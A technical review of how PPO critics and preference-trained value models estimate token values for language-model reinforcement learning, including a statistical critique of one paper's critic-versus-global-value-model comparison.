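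Explained variance, a widely used diagnostic, can miss a constant offset in the critic's estimates. *T1* tracks this measure, which is the fraction of the variance in returns that the critic accounts for. The usual formula compares the variance of the critic's errors with the variance of the returns, so a critic that is 0.3 too low everywhere gets the same score as an otherwise identical critic with no offset.

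### Narrowing coverage

PPO tends to make a policy more deterministic because it keeps raising the probability of tokens that worked well. Wang and colleagues reported that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, fell faster under standard PPO than under their variant. As the policy's answers become more alike, the critic trains on fewer kinds of prefix.

Suppose the policy starts out using two methods equally often and ends up using one of them 99% of the time. In a batch of 512 answers, the other method appears about 256 times at the start and about 5 times at the end. If the critic's predictions for that method are off by 0.5, their expected contribution to the mean squared error falls from 0.125 to 0.0025, so training does little to correct them. Training on the common method may also make these predictions worse, because it changes weights that the critic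 uses for both methods.

These wrong predictions do little harm to the policy, which rarely writes such answers. They matter more if the policy would have done better with the abandoned method, because at low λ a wrong prediction can keep the policy from returning to it. Another model may still use that method half the time, and on its answers the same wrong predictions would again contribute 0.125 to the error. A critic can therefore become more accurate on its own policy's answers and less accurate on other models' answers.

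Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation when they say that the critic predicts best for outputs that are likely under its policy. They tested the critic from the end of PPO training on answers by several other models. If the policy had nearly stopped changing by then, the critic's lag behind it should have been small, but the range of outputs in the critic's training data may have been at its narrowest. This narrowing is therefore a more plausible cause of the critic's poor pair accuracy than lag. If it was the cause, the critic could still have been accurate on its own policy's outputs.

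The critic's data can also change because developers filter it. Many developers exclude truncated answers (those that hit the length limit) from training because their scores are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of filtering while training Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they removed truncated answers from both the policy's and the critic's data, the score of the completed answers rose, but almost every answer eventually hit the limit and the overall score stayed low. Training was more stable and scores were higher when they filtered only the policy's data.

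A critic trained only on completed answers learns the average return of completed answers. If a policy finishes half its answers to a prompt, and these earn 0.8 while the rest earn 0, the correct value is 0.4 but the filtered critic learns 0.8. Zhou and colleagues show that if the critic is accurate and each whole answer is treated as a single action, removing unfinished answers from the training data of both the policy and the critic makes PPO maximize the score among completed answers, with no direct incentive to finish. When the policy narrows, the critic loses data about some prefixes, but its targets for the remaining prefixes aren't distorted in this way, because the outcomes are still a fair sample of what the policy earns from them.

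### Evidence from games and simulated robots

Researchers studied value networks under changing policies in other areas of reinforcement learning before the recent work on language models. These older experiments used much smaller networks, and most had rewards throughout an episode instead of a single score at the end.

Ilyas and colleagues examined PPO and a related method, trust region policy optimization, on simulated walking and hopping robots. The value networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained on 2,048 steps of experience per iteration. On held-out data, their predictions closely matched the training targets but were off from the true values by about 50%. The targets were easier to match because, with λ = 0.95, they include the network's own earlier predictions. On their training data, the networks' error against actual returns was also small. This pattern suggests overfitting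 to small batches at least as much as a critic that lags behind the policy.

The same team also fitted a value function to 5 million steps from the current policy. Using it as the baseline made the policy's gradient estimates much less noisy than using the ordinary value network. At 2,048 steps per iteration, collecting that much data would take more than 2,400 iterations, and PPO would have changed the policy long before then. The changing policy therefore also harms the critic indirectly, by limiting how much data is available for each version of the policy. Even so, agents with the inaccurate value network earned almost ten times as much reward as agents with no baseline. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, offer another explanation for poor fits, that value networks get stuck in local optima. Their method searches among perturbed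 copies of the network for a better one.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, found signs that PPO trains its value function too little. They separated policy training from value training on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Their method ran 32 iterations of ordinary PPO, then made several more passes over all the data collected, with the value targets held fixed. One pass per batch was nearly optimal for the policy, although standard PPO had done best with three. They concluded that the extra passes in standard PPO had helped mainly by training the value function more. In their method, increasing the number of passes over the stored data improved results up to about six.

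With the settings Cobbe and colleagues published, the stored data came to about 2 million steps, some of it from a policy 32 iterations old. The extra training evidently helped more than the lag and outdated targets hurt, although Cobbe's team warns that too many passes risk overfitting to recent data. The passes also transferred features from the value function to the policy. The team believes this transfer mattered more in these games than a more accurate value function, so the result is only weak evidence about the critic's accuracy.

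Constant change might also damage a network's ability to learn, an effect known as loss of plasticity. Moalla and colleagues tested for this in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting. They measured how well saved copies of each network could fit a fixed set of arbitrary targets with a fixed amount of training. Both the critic and the policy got worse at this as PPO training went on. In the lag formula, this would lower κ, and the critic would fall further behind a policy improving at the same rate.

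Moalla and colleagues also increased the number of passes over each batch to strengthen the effects of changing data, which made the policy's internal features deteriorate sooner. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots. The critic's features usually deteriorated after the policy's performance had fallen, so the critic did not drive these collapses. The exception was Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, where the critic's features deteriorated first. A single score per answer is also a rare reward, but Moalla and colleagues caution against comparing reward sparsity across different kinds of environment. Their networks were small and had no normalization layers or Transformers, so the result may not carry over to language models.

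### What remains when the policy stands still

Holding the policy fixed removes both shifts, so it directly tests whether drift explains the critic's inaccuracy. Wang and colleagues trained critics on answers from a fixed Qwen3-8B-Base policy and checked whether the predicted values rose and fell along an answer in the same direction as estimates from repeated sampling. The standard critic got the direction right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and only 51.2% of the time when they counted only changes larger than the noise in the estimates.

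Policy change can't be the cause of that failure, but it may worsen it, since the critic's accuracy on this test fell below chance in the same team's full PPO runs. The test also measures only the direction of changes within an answer. A critic could fail it and still predict the policy's overall success rate on each prompt well, and lag affects those predictions too.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan et al., 2026) proposes two reasons for such failures that would apply even to a fixed policy. With λ = 1 and a single final score, every prefix of an answer has the same training target. The critic can therefore lower its loss on any one answer by making its predictions more alike, although the true values may differ sharply. Neighbouring prefixes also share almost all of their text, so training on every token produces many nearly identical updates. With unlimited data, the best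 prediction would still be the true value at each prefix, because different answers from similar prefixes end differently. Both effects therefore come from limited data, and they could also affect a frozen value model trained on one score per answer.

### Why PPO trains the critic on current answers

Both shifts are side effects of training the critic on the policy's latest answers, which provide data about exactly the values PPO requires. Narrowing is partly a benefit, because the critic's capacity is used for the answers that matter for the next update.

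Training on broader data can make the critic's targets less relevant to the current policy. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reports that a value function fitted to collected trajectories becomes biased towards the policy that collected them. To address this, it trains the value functions on trajectories pooled from two buffers. If the buffers come from different policies, pooling widens coverage, but each target depends on the next action taken by whichever policy collected that trajectory. Without a correction, the fitted values reflect a mixture of the two policies and may be wrong for both.

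Freezing the value model removes the instability of joint training, but the values it should predict still shift as the policy changes. A joint critic's lag stays near $g/\kappa$ and shrinks when the policy settles, whereas a frozen model's error can keep growing as long as the policy's values keep moving away from its predictions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model's guidance may fail when conditions change a lot during training. A frozen model that takes only the prefix as input makes the same prediction whatever the policy. One that also takes in examples of the current policy's behaviour could in principle adjust without retraining.

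## How a value model is fitted to preference data

The meaning of the global value model's predictions depends on which language models wrote the answers in its training data and how the developers turned preferences into numbers.

### Data, labels and loss

Huang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 grades the answers as a substitute for human preferences. In one set of experiments, they used 30% of the dataset to fine-tune a base model, 50% to train the value model and 20% for reinforcement learning. They trained the PPO baseline's reward model on the same 50%, so neither method had more preference data than the other.

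Every finished answer needs a numerical label. Absolute grades, such as those from GPT-4, can be used directly, or a reward model can score each answer. The simplest option is to label the preferred answer in each pair +1 and the rejected one −1. Huang and colleagues tried both reward-model scores and ±1 labels.

The value model starts as a copy of the supervised model with a value head, a linear layer that outputs one number at every token. It takes in the prefix and also some sample answers, $\tau$, which indicate how a particular policy behaves. Training minimizes a temporal-difference loss:

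$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, a_t) - Y_t\big)^2\Big], \qquad Y_t = r_t + Q_\phi(\tau, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

The discount is 1, so it drops out of the target $Y_t$. The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, where it equals the label. The target for the last prediction is therefore the label, and the target for every earlier prediction is the next prediction. The formula uses action values, but because there is no reward before the last token, the action value of a token is the value of the prefix that ends with it.

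The first version of the paper, titled *Lean and Mean*, adds a rescaling step. If most answers in the dataset are good, training can push the predictions to extreme positive values, so *Lean and Mean* subtracts the batch average from each prediction and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. A rescaled prediction describes how a token compares with others in its batch, and its absolute level has no fixed meaning.

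After training, the team froze the value model and used its predictions to train the policy.

### What the loss converges to

Suppose ten answers in the dataset begin with the same prefix, and the grader preferred seven of them. With ±1 labels, the average label is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The loss moves the model's value for the prefix towards this average by using the value of the prefix with the next token added as the target. Suppose six of the ten answers continue with one token and five of those six were preferred. That longer prefix has a value of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The other four continue with a different token, and two of them were preferred, so that longer prefix has a value of 0. The original prefix therefore has the target 0.67 six times and 0 four times, which averages 0.4.

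In general, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction for a prefix $s$ converges to

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\text{label}(y) \mid y \text{ begins with } s\,\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, the mixture of models that wrote the dataset. With ±1 labels, this equals twice the share of preferred answers minus 1. (The result assumes that the training code treats the next prediction as a constant when it computes the gradient, as is standard. Otherwise each update would also pull later predictions towards earlier ones, and the model would settle on something other than the average label.)

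The mixture varies by prefix, because models that write a prefix more often get more weight there. Suppose policies A and B from the multiplication example wrote the dataset, with a label of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prefix has value 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. If A wrote it three times as often as B, the fitted value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is 0.1 too high for A and 0.3 too low for B. Conditioning on sample answers could in principle help the value model distinguish the two policies.

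A ±1 label also depends on the other answer in the pair. A mediocre answer gets +1 if it was paired with a worse one and −1 if it was paired with a better one. The fitted value therefore describes how often answers from a prefix were preferred to the answers they were paired with in the dataset. If the policy has improved until its answers are better than those, the fitted value could be high at nearly every prefix and would differ less between good and bad tokens.

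### Prompt difficulty

Each preference pair gives its prompt one +1 label and one −1 label, so the average label at every prompt, before any response tokens, is 0. Suppose the current policy answers "What is 2 + 2?" correctly 98% of the time and a hard competition problem 5% of the time. A value model trained on these labels should predict 0 for both prompts, however much data it has, because the labels contain no information about which prompt is harder.

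Reward-model scores aren't reliably comparable across prompts, because the Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model may still learn to give lower scores on harder prompts, but only indirectly, through similarities between prompts. Absolute grades are comparable across prompts because the grader applies one scale to all of them.

This gap doesn't lower pair accuracy, because both answers in a test pair share a prompt and therefore its difficulty. But on most prompts, the model's values could be far from estimates made by repeated sampling. These errors would probably harm the policy less than one might expect from their size, because an error that is the same at every prefix for a given prompt acts mostly as a baseline.

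Balanced labels may even help with ranking. Suppose a critic trains on 0-or-1 outcomes, and the success rate is 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the other half. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and predicting each prompt's average removes 0.16 of it. The critic could therefore eliminate 64% of its error and still rank answers to the same prompt no better than chance. A model trained on balanced ±1 labels can't reduce its error from the prompt alone, so it can only improve by learning from the answers.

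### What else could make the model accurate

The preference labels stay the same throughout training, so the value model's targets are fixed, while a PPO critic's targets change. The labelled answers also come from several models and include both strong and weak writing. Late in PPO training, a critic trains mostly on the narrow range of answers its own policy still produces. Measuring pair accuracy on answers from several models therefore favours the value model, which was trained on broader data.

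Developers can also train on a fixed dataset many times, whereas PPO soon discards each batch. More passes increase the risk that the model overfits by memorizing individual labels. Yuan and colleagues suspected this kind of overfitting in their longest run of critic pretraining. Huang and colleagues limited how much the network could change by training it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

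The loss probably doesn't explain any advantage. It corresponds to λ = 0, so the label directly trains only the prediction at the last token. This is a more extreme case of the reward decay that Yuan and colleagues found in standard PPO. If the model were a table with one entry per prefix, and every entry updated at the same time, the label on a 500-token answer would take 500 rounds to affect the prediction at the first token. A neural network spreads the information faster because the same weights produce all the predictions, but it still needs repeated training.

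Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, avoid this delay by using the whole answer's reward as the target at every token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(s_t)[a_t] - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

With unlimited data, this regression converges to the same average as the temporal-difference loss. The network outputs a number for every token in the vocabulary, so it can evaluate all next tokens in one pass. However, the loss trains only the number for the token that comes next in the answer, and the other numbers depend on generalization from other prefixes.

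### Sparse prefixes and shared labels

The prefix with ten answers is unrealistic, because UltraFeedback has only four answers per prompt and they soon diverge. If two answers had an 80% chance of agreeing on each next token, only about 1% of pairs would still be identical after 20 tokens. Beyond that point, almost every prefix in the dataset belongs to a single answer, so its average label is that answer's own label, +1 or −1. A model that fitted the data perfectly would predict that label at every token from there on.

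The network therefore has to generalize to predict intermediate values such as 0.4. It treats prefixes from different prompts as similar, and its prediction reflects how often answers with such prefixes were preferred. This can work well for common features, such as a refusal or an obvious factual error near the start. It is less reliable for a long derivation, because whether a step is right depends on details that no other prefix in the dataset shares.

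Every token in an answer has the same label. If a rejected answer contains 200 correct tokens and then one mistake, the label counts against all 200. Other answers with similar openings can offset this, but only if the dataset contains enough of them.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the token values with the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" One answer correctly states that Beijing is not an island, and the value model gives its "not" a value of 0.21. In an answer that calls Beijing an island, "is" has a value of −0.62 and "an" −0.48. The researchers treat these low values as penalties for incorrect tokens. The values are also consistent with the model predicting an average label, since an answer that has begun to call Beijing an island will probably be rejected however it continues. This is a single chosen example, so it can't establish how often the model locates errors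 correctly.

### From token values to an answer's score

Huang and colleagues measured pair accuracy with the mean of each answer's token values and with six percentiles. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest value in the answer and the 99th is close to the highest. They did this for two value models, one trained on reward-model scores and one on preference labels:

| Summary of the token values | Pair accuracy, reward-model labels (%) | Pair accuracy, preference labels (%) |
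|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| 1st percentile | 56.0 | 58.6 |
| 5th percentile | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| 10th percentile | 59.8 | 64.0 |
| 90th percentile | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| 95th percentile | 60.3 | 65.8 |
| 99th percentile | 59.9 | 64.1 |

The mean works best in both columns, probably because one badly estimated token value can change an extreme percentile but hardly affects an average. The comparison doesn't include the value at the last token, which in theory would be the natural choice because it is the model's prediction for the complete answer. The mean also includes predictions from early in the answer, when the model had seen little of it.

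Training on preference labels did better than training on reward-model scores on every summary, by 3.3 points on the mean. This is plausibly because a value model trained on scores inherits the reward model's mistakes and also has to fit differences in score between prompts, which don't count towards pair accuracy.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Before rounding, all seven preference figures are multiples of 0.05, as a test on 2,000 pairs would produce. The reward-model figures are not, so the two models were probably tested on different numbers of pairs. The reward-model column is also identical to the results in *Lean and Mean* for a value model that started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Its labels came from UltraRM, an existing 13-billion-parameter reward model. The table is good evidence that either kind of label can produce a value model that ranks answers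 better than chance, but weaker evidence that preference labels are better.

### Bradley-Terry training on partial answers

A developer can also skip numerical labels and train on comparisons between partial answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, cut both answers in a pair to the same length $i$, because, as they prove, training on finished answers alone leaves the scores of partial ones arbitrary. They assume that the beginning of the preferred answer is also the preferred beginning:

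$$\mathcal{L}^{i}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c^{1:i}) - r_\phi(x, y_r^{1:i})\big)$$

People would find it hard to compare unfinished answers, so the label is interpreted as information about the full answer each prefix led to. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that the first one's full answer beats the second one's in the dataset. As with the global value model, this probability depends on which models wrote the answers.

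The scores are on a different scale from values. If answers from one prefix beat answers from another 70% of the time, the first prefix scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the second. Averaging the scores of a prefix's continuations doesn't give the correct score for the prefix. Suppose a prefix leads equally often to two continuations that beat a given rival 90% and 50% of the time. The prefix wins 70% of the time overall, but the average of the two continuations' scores corresponds to 75%. Equal-length comparisons also don't determine how scores at one length relate to scores at another, since adding a constant to every score at length 50 would not change the loss. The scores can rank possible next tokens, but without further adjustment they can't replace a critic's predictions in GAE, which subtracts values at successive lengths.

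Rashid and colleagues tested their method by using the scores to guide a fixed language model's choice of tokens. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward was 1.57 when the guiding reward model was trained only on finished answers and 2.06 when it was also trained on partial ones (standard errors of about 0.2). On UltraFeedback, the averages were 0.01 and 0.21 (standard errors of 0.12). These rewards came from a separate reward model, so the gains show that the partial-answer scores were useful for choosing tokens, but not that they matched any policy's expected return. In the summary task, the benefit levelled off once the training data had about one and a half times as many partial answers as finished ones, perhaps because prefixes of the same answer share so much text.

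*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion instead of its average one. That method alternates between Bradley-Terry training on finished answers and a second loss that moves each prefix's score towards the score of its best next token:

$$r(x, y^{1:i}) = \max_{v}\; r(x, [y^{1:i}, v])$$

The best completion of a prefix doesn't depend on which policy writes the rest, so the correct score stays the same when the policy changes. But this score usually overestimates the reward a policy will earn. For example, the multiplication prefix would score 1 because it can still lead to a correct answer, although policy A earns only 0.2 from it.

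### Reading values from a preference-trained policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or value model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that such a policy still contains information about values. Their starting point is the policy $\pi^*$ that would earn the most reward after the KL penalty. For this policy, the log ratio at each token equals the reward plus the change in value:

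$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

This is the token's advantage under the best policy. If all the reward comes at the end, adding up the log ratios over a prefix cancels the intermediate values and leaves

$$\beta \sum_{k<t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} = V^*(s_t) - V^*(x)$$

Xie and colleagues call a model that computes values from these log ratios an implicit value model, and one trained by regression an explicit value model. An implicit value model gives a prefix's value only relative to the prompt's. The prompt's value, $V^*(x)$, cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the model doesn't have to learn it. As with ±1 labels, the fitted values don't reflect how difficult the prompt is.

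The values also belong to a different policy. Working backwards from the end of the answer, Rafailov and colleagues' equations give

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

This formula weights good completions more heavily than an ordinary average does, and a smaller β increases the weighting. Suppose the reference model earns +1 from a prefix 7 times in 10 and −1 otherwise. The methods then assign these scores to the same prefix:

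| Method | What the score estimates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on ±1 labels | average label | 0.4 |
| Bradley-Terry on partial answers | log odds of beating a rival prefix | 0.85 above the rival |
| Best completion | highest reachable reward | 1 |
| Implicit value, β = 1 | value under the best policy, after the KL penalty | 0.70, minus the prompt's value |
| Implicit value, β = 0.1 | the same, with a weaker penalty | 0.96, minus the prompt's value |

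Using these scores interchangeably to estimate the current policy's return would introduce errors as large as 0.6, even if every model had fitted its own target perfectly.

The evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens is mostly qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, then edited a correct summary of a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The log ratios changed mainly at these two errors. The researchers also searched for answers with high total probability under the DPO policy, which in their theory is equivalent to searching by value. Keeping five candidates during the search improved the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more made the results worse and the answers much longer, which they interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit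 reward.

Length is a particular problem for implicit values. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log ratio averages below zero on tokens that the reference model generates, because the best policy would on average have chosen better ones. A long, ordinary answer can therefore accumulate a lower implicit value than a short one.

Implicit values may also depend too heavily on exact wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives a formula for how a training step on one answer changes the implicit reward of another. One term compares the answers token by token, and it is largest when both contain the same token in places where the model gave a different token a high probability. Training on one phrasing may therefore transfer poorly to a paraphrase. A value head instead takes the network's internal features as input, and these can be similar for two phrasings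 that share few words.

### What a preference reveals

All of these methods assume that graders prefer the answer with the higher reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead prefer behaviour with less regret, meaning behaviour closer to the best possible decisions. For example, if two half-finished solutions have both earned no reward so far, a model based on reward collected predicts no preference between them, while a model based on regret predicts that people will prefer the one with fewer mistakes. In the paper's experiments, the regret model predicted real human preferences better and led to policies that matched those preferences more closely.

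Regret can be written with optimal advantages. The probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in 1} A^*(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in 2} A^*(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

For a finished answer, the advantages add up to $r(x, y) - V^*(x)$. Two finished answers to the same prompt share the same $V^*(x)$, so the difference between their total advantages equals the difference between their rewards. We therefore can't tell from standard preference pairs whether the grader was judging reward or regret, and a value model trained on ±1 labels would be the same in either case. The distinction would matter if graders compared partial answers, or if they gave absolute grades and were more lenient on hard prompts.

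Where the difference between reward and regret matters, confusing them can ruin a value model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if preferences reflect regret but a developer fits them as reward, the fitted function is the optimal advantage. Suppose the developer then trains a value model to predict the sum of these supposed rewards over the rest of an answer. An optimal next token has an advantage of zero, so under the best policy the correct prediction is zero at every prefix. A flawless partial answer would have the same value as one with an irreparable error, because the best policy adds no further regret to either.

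*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids this mistake by not fitting a reward. It replaces the advantage in the regret model with the policy's log-probability and trains the policy directly by supervised learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version that uses the log ratio to a reference policy, the same expression that Rafailov and colleagues derive for DPO. Values read from such a policy are again relative to the starting point and are those of the best policy, whereas a PPO critic has to predict the reward the current policy will earn.

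## The direct comparison of the two kinds of value model

Huang and colleagues measured the pair accuracy of the critic from the end of PPO training, when the policy had converged, and tested the global value model (GVM) in the same way. The GVM was more accurate in all four comparisons, by 5.8 to 7.5 percentage points.

### The test and its results

One set of test pairs came from a held-out part of UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the GVM's training answers. The other came from the test split of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared assistants' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

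| Test pairs | Base model | GVM (%) | PPO critic (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 68.1 | 60.6 | 7.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 57.6 | 6.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B | 63.3 | 57.5 | 5.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B | 60.8 | 53.8 | 7.0 |

Neither kind of model ranks answers especially well. The GVM misranks about a third of the UltraFeedback pairs, and the Mistral critic is barely better than guessing on HH-RLHF. Still, the gap between the two kinds of model is large compared with the effect of model size. A GVM built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.6% on UltraFeedback, which is 4.5 points below the 8-billion-parameter GVM but 3 points above the 8-billion-parameter critic.

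The GVM trained on the dataset's labelled answers, while the critic trained on the policy's own answers to about 10,000 prompts set aside for reinforcement learning.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the critic being tied to a policy that keeps changing. They call the GVM "policy-agnostic" because it uses a large set of preferences to learn which tokens raise or lower the eventual reward.

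This explanation conflates several possible causes. The critic could rank answers poorly because its training targets kept changing, because it trained on too narrow a range of answers, or because the returns it learned to predict aren't what the test measures. Only the first requires the policy to change during training, and the accuracy figures are compatible with any of the three.

### Could the gap be chance?

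The paper doesn't give the number of test pairs, error bars or results from repeated training runs. Most of its accuracy figures for GVMs built on Llama models are again multiples of 0.05, which points to 2,000 pairs. If the test had $n$ pairs and the two models' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 2,000 pairs, the formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for either base model on UltraFeedback, so the gaps are 4.5 to 5 standard errors wide. The formula treats the two value models' mistakes as independent, but both probably fail on many of the same difficult pairs, which would make the true standard error smaller. With only 400 pairs, both UltraFeedback gaps would still be at least two standard errors wide. The smallest gap, for Llama on HH-RLHF, would be that wide with about 570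 pairs.

These calculations account only for chance in which pairs were included in the test. A second PPO run with a different random seed would produce a different policy and critic, and we can't tell from one run how much the critic's accuracy would vary. The two base models serve as a rough repeat, and the GVM was more accurate by a similar margin on both. The HH-RLHF results aren't further repeats, because they come from the same trained models. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why the GVM was more accurate, but the measured gap could easily be off by a few points.

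### How the test scores an answer

The paper's main text mentions a "Bellman-style backup" for reducing an answer's token values to one number, but the GVM's UltraFeedback scores match the appendix's figures for a plain average over tokens.

Summarizing the values by their 1st percentile instead of their average lowers the Llama 3 8B GVM's accuracy from 68.1% to 57.2%, a drop larger than the gap between the GVM and the critic. Huang and colleagues report the critic's accuracy only with the average, so the critic might be more accurate with a different summary.

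The critic's value near the end of the answer is the obvious candidate, because PPO trains it almost directly on the reward model's score. Averaging can misorder a pair even if the critic knows the current policy's expected returns exactly, as these values at four evenly spaced points in two answers illustrate:

| | Values along the answer | Average | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
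| Rejected answer | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.1 |

The same thing can happen to the GVM, but less often, because its early predictions reflect how UltraFeedback answers tended to end, and the UltraFeedback test answers come from the same mixture of models. Averaging therefore probably favours the GVM.

Huang and colleagues could reasonably reply that they applied the same rule to both models, and that comparing last values would only show whether the critic can score a nearly finished answer, which a reward model already does. But the score a perfect critic would get is still unknown. A researcher could estimate it by having the final policy complete each test prefix many times, averaging the rewards to get a value for each prefix, and then averaging those values over each answer. If these nearly exact values ranked only 62% of pairs correctly, the critic's 60.6% would be close to the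 best that any critic for this policy could do.

### Unfamiliar answers

The UltraFeedback test favors the GVM, because the GVM trained on answers from the same collection, graded by the same grader. Some of the gap might therefore reflect the similarity between its training data and the test data rather than how well either model learned its own task.

The HH-RLHF results partly address this objection, because the prompts and answers in that test were new to the GVM too. If familiarity with UltraFeedback explained most of the gap, the gap should have shrunk sharply on HH-RLHF. It fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points with Llama and stayed at about 7 with Mistral, so familiarity with UltraFeedback probably explains at most a small part of it.

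Huang and colleagues also conclude from this test that the GVM's estimates "remain robust under shift". The GVM stayed more accurate than the critic, but its accuracy didn't hold up noticeably better. When the test moved to HH-RLHF, the GVM lost 4.8 points with Llama and 3.7 with Mistral, while the critic lost 3.1 and 3.8.

The GVM still benefits from broader training data in the HH-RLHF test, since in both tests the critic scored answers from sources it wasn't trained on. The paper doesn't compare the two models on pairs in which the PPO policy wrote both answers. Huang and colleagues' own explanation implies that the critic should predict best on such pairs, so the GVM's lead might shrink or disappear. This experiment would have needed little extra setup, since the team already had GPT-4o judge its policies' answers to held-out prompts for a different part of the paper.

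Broad training data is central to the method, and the GVM's ability to judge anyone's answers is a good reason to use it. That advantage is weaker evidence that coupling made the critic inaccurate, because developers could give a joint critic broad data too, for example by training it on the UltraFeedback answers before PPO begins. Testing such a critic would separate the effect of broad data from the effect of a changing policy.

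### Unequal amounts of data

The critic may also have seen far fewer answers than the GVM. In the experiments that started from base models, the dataset split gave the GVM roughly 2.5 times as many prompts as the critic. Each of the GVM's prompts had two to four labelled answers, for a total of about 50,000 to 100,000.

PPO's reward for Llama 3 8B peaked at about 1,250 steps, with a stated batch size of 8. If that is the total across all eight GPUs, the critic had trained on about 10,000 answers by then, or about one per prompt. If each GPU had a batch of 8, the critic had trained on about 80,000 answers, which is close to the GVM's total, but they still covered only 10,000 prompts. PPO made four passes over each batch, which let the critic learn more from each answer but didn't add new answers.

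The critic's smaller dataset would lower its accuracy even if the policy never changed. This imbalance in Huang and colleagues' comparison is realistic, because the policy has to write every answer that the critic trains on, which is slow, while the labelled answers already exist. But a fair test of the coupling explanation would give both models the same number of answers to the same number of prompts.

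### The GVM against a reward model

The critic was also at a disadvantage because it learned from a reward model's scores rather than directly from the preference data. How much this matters depends on how accurately the reward model ranks the test pairs, which Huang and colleagues don't report for UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They do use RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs for testing reward models, to compare the GVM with a reward model trained on the same data. In RewardBench's chat category, the two answers in a pair are fairly easy to tell apart. Its hard chat category includes trick questions and attractive answers that don't do what the instruction asks.

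| RewardBench category | Llama GVM (%) | Llama reward model (%) | Mistral GVM (%) | Mistral reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.3 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 93.8 |
| Hard chat | 67.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 52.4 |
| Safety | 66.8 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Reasoning | 79.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 60.3 |
| Average of the four | 75.5 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 67.7 |

The reward model and the GVM have similar average scores, but their scores differ by category. The reward model is much better on easy chat, by 18 points with Mistral. The GVM is 9 points better on hard chat with both base models, and the Mistral reward model does little better than guessing there. The GVM is also better on reasoning, by 14 points with Llama and 4 with Mistral. On safety, each scores higher with one of the two base models.

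Huang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training losses. In their view, the Bradley-Terry loss compares whole answers and so captures overall preference well on easy cases, while the temporal-difference loss makes the GVM learn a value at every token and generalize better to hard ones. The results fit this explanation, but the two models differed in more than their losses. The reward model was trained with a learning rate ten times as high (2e-5 against 2e-6) and with batches of 4 instead of 32. Its score also came from the finished answer, whereas the GVM's score included its early predictions. That difference alone could make the GVM less accurate on easy pairs. It might even help the GVM on hard pairs, if a polished ending inflates the reward model's score for the worse answer.

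There is also some reason to doubt that the temporal-difference loss helps. In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) replaced the standard temporal-difference loss with what they call a value alignment loss, and learning from preference data improved substantially. They tested their own method, not the GVM, so this is only weak evidence that the GVM may rank answers well despite its loss.

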